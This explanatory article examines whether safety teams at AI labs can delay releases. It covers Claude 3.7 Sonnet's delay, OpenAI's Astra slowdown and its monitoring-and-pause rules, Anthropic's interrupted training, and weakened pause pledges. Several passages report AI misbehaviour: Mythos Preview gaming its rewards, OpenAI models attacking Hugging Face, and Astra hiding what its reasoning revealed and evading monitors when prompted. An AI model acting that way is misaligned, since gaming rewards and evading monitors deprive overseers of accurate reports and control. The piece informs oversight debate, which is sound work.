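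Google DeepMind's and xAI's frameworks leave it unclear who can halt a release, and the reviewers found that Meta's framework gives its board no power over releases. They also recommended that OpenAI stop its leaders from overriding the Safety Advisory Group. Leaders could then no longer reject advice they dislike, but the group might still hesitate to give it because they choose its members.

### Results that held up a Claude model

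In February 2025, five members of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team received results from a controlled trial that indicated the forthcoming Claude 3.7 Sonnet could help terrorists make biological weapons. They spent hours on the data without establishing whether the model was safe. Anthropic delayed the release for ten days, according to Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site that retells a TIME article from March 2026.

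An ambiguous result was enough to delay Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model, even though Anthropic later judged that the model was well short of the threshold for stronger safeguards. The delay became widely known only after the team's head, Logan Graham, recalled it about a year later.

Tests can also change who gets a model. Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of unknown software flaws and wrote working attacks for some, sometimes for under $50 a run. In June 2026, Anthropic gave the public Fable 5, a version with more safeguards. Anthropic product manager Dianne Penn said the company was being "deliberately more conservative", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

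### OpenAI's slowdown of Astra

OpenAI's rules require safeguards during development, not just before release, once a model reaches the "Critical" level. In August 2026 this requirement affected Astra, which was still in development. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level for hacking, a conclusion it had come to the night before.

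| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
| --- | --- |
| After its models attacked Hugging Face | Paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models |
| 7 August | Paused work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements |
| 18 August | Still had its largest planned training run on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run, intended for later versions of Astra |
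| 1 September | Concluded that Astra was at the Critical level and that its safeguards were sufficient |
| 3 September | Released Astra, with tighter limits on its most advanced hacking abilities |

Less than four weeks passed between the first announcement and the release. OpenAI hadn't published an earlier launch date, so outsiders can't calculate how long the delay was. OpenAI did report "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

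Some staff also gained authority that doesn't depend on the chief executive. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the work unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes another new check, an alignment test that can block internal use of a model. The test partly addresses a complaint in the Future of Life Institute's index that outside testing had finished only after a period of broad internal use.

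It is unclear how much of the slowdown resulted from the safety teams' advice, because OpenAI did not say at the time who made the decision. The first pause followed the attack on Hugging Face, which would have put pressure on OpenAI even if nobody had tested Astra. A White House official told Axios that the company had volunteered its plan to delay the release, so there is no sign that the government ordered the delay.

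OpenAI had expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any model reached the Critical level, but on 18 August the company was still promising to revise it.

OpenAI released Astra despite one unfavourable result. Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what its written reasoning revealed, and it could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI replied that the tests were deliberately adversarial and that Astra was less likely to violate safety restrictions overall. That is a reasonable defence, but the company still launched its most capable hacking model after finding that one of its protections had become weaker.

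### Interrupted training at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes several times the company interrupted model development before public release. In February 2026 it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model was learning to game its rewards. In April it stopped all changes to its main training tasks for about a month. Staff found problems in more than 10% of the tasks and put those tasks back only after fixing them.

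Also in April, Anthropic's security team began directing a company-wide effort that took priority over research and other work where necessary. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work.

This is fairly strong evidence that security staff could interrupt commercial work, although the account comes from Anthropic. The checks on training were less reliable. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed real problems as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in training for longer.

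### Eleven months without classifiers

From the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 until April 2026, Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on conversations with outside contractors who gave feedback on its models. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that about 50,000 people had access without these classifiers and generated around 133 million exchanges.

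Anthropic said a setting intended only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the records of flagged conversations, so the usual reviews couldn't reveal the problem. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, often poorly. Anthropic acknowledged that one of these vendors could probably have hired someone seeking a weapon, for instance as a red-teamer.

The company later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message the people had sent. Of the 1,197 conversations it flagged as high risk, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming. These figures make widespread misuse unlikely, though one model could miss a well-disguised request.

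There is no evidence that an executive overruled the Safeguards team in this case. The team had persuaded the company about what protections the model needed, but the company failed to apply them everywhere. A veto over releases wouldn't have helped, because nobody knew the protections were incomplete.

### Less time for testing

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to assess new models, down from months. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation.

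The Preparedness Framework that OpenAI published that month fits this explanation. Every model it covers goes through automated tests. Slower work, such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies, happens when the Safety Advisory Group asks for it.

Automation can save time without making a test worse, especially if the test is a set of hacking puzzles, but it can't easily replace a trial that measures how much a model helps people. The result that delayed the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet came from a controlled trial, yet the Future of Life Institute found in 2026 that no company had run human trials of this kind on the flagship models it examined. A team with only a few days may not have time to produce the evidence that would justify a delay.

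### Weaker promises to pause

The institute's reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause if their models became too dangerous.

Anthropic had promised to stop training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. In February 2026 it replaced this promise with a commitment to consider pausing, depending on what competitors were doing. It argued that the world could become less safe if a careful developer stopped while others continued without strong protections.

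OpenAI changed its safety framework in April 2025. According to Fortune (2025), the company might now release a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk". The framework is a little stricter than Fortune's description. OpenAI may relax its safeguards only if it confirms what the rival has done, announces the change and judges that the overall risk won't rise meaningfully. Its safeguards must also remain stronger than the rival's. OpenAI argues that once a competitor has released a dangerous model, OpenAI's safeguards can do less to reduce the total risk.

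The reviewers said Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had also backtracked. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* includes no explanation from either company and quotes a reply only from Mistral. Axios also notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns.

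Anthropic's argument has some merit, because a pause by one company doesn't stop the others. But if every company adopts the same exception, each can cite the others as a reason to continue. The change also weakens a company's safety staff, because a red team that shows a model is too dangerous may now also have to win an argument about competitors, where its expertise counts for less.

A company can still slow down alone under the new wording. OpenAI did so with Astra a month after the index came out, and Anthropic interrupted some of its training that summer. Both companies have endorsed a wider pause, but only if their main rivals stop at the same time under terms that everyone can verify.

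### When the government suspended Fable 5

No internal team is known to have forced a company to withdraw a leading model, but the US Commerce Department did so in June 2026. Within days of Fable 5's public release, it ordered Anthropic to suspend the model under export controls, citing national security. The order also covered Mythos 5, and similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

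The dispute was awkward for the heads of the Frontier Red Team and Safeguards, who were due to meet department officials. They are supposed to warn Anthropic about its models, but they presumably had to help it argue for keeping those models available.

The order gives executives a commercial reason to listen to their own safety staff, because if they ignore a warning they now risk losing the product a few days after launch. It doesn't prove that Anthropic's internal checks had failed, since a government may restrict a technology for reasons other than weak safeguards.

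### Decisions that nobody announces

Outsiders can't count the dangerous models that companies quietly abandon. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal system called Model 2, which it had no plans to release, but the disclosure doesn't show whether safety staff objected, the model was too expensive to run, or Anthropic never intended it as a product.

The known cases may therefore understate the teams' influence. A team may also succeed without delaying anything, as when Anthropic began preparing stronger protections before Claude Opus 4 was finished. If engineers expect a red team to object, they have a reason to fix problems beforehand.

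Secrecy also hides cases where leaders overrule their staff, and companies have more reason to publicise a careful delay than an ignored warning. The few public delays therefore do not show that there were many secret vetoes.

OpenAI could provide better evidence, without revealing much about its models, by publishing how often its Safety Advisory Group asked for a delay or stronger safeguards and how often the company's leaders refused. OpenAI's framework requires it to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can request a summary of the group's recommendations.
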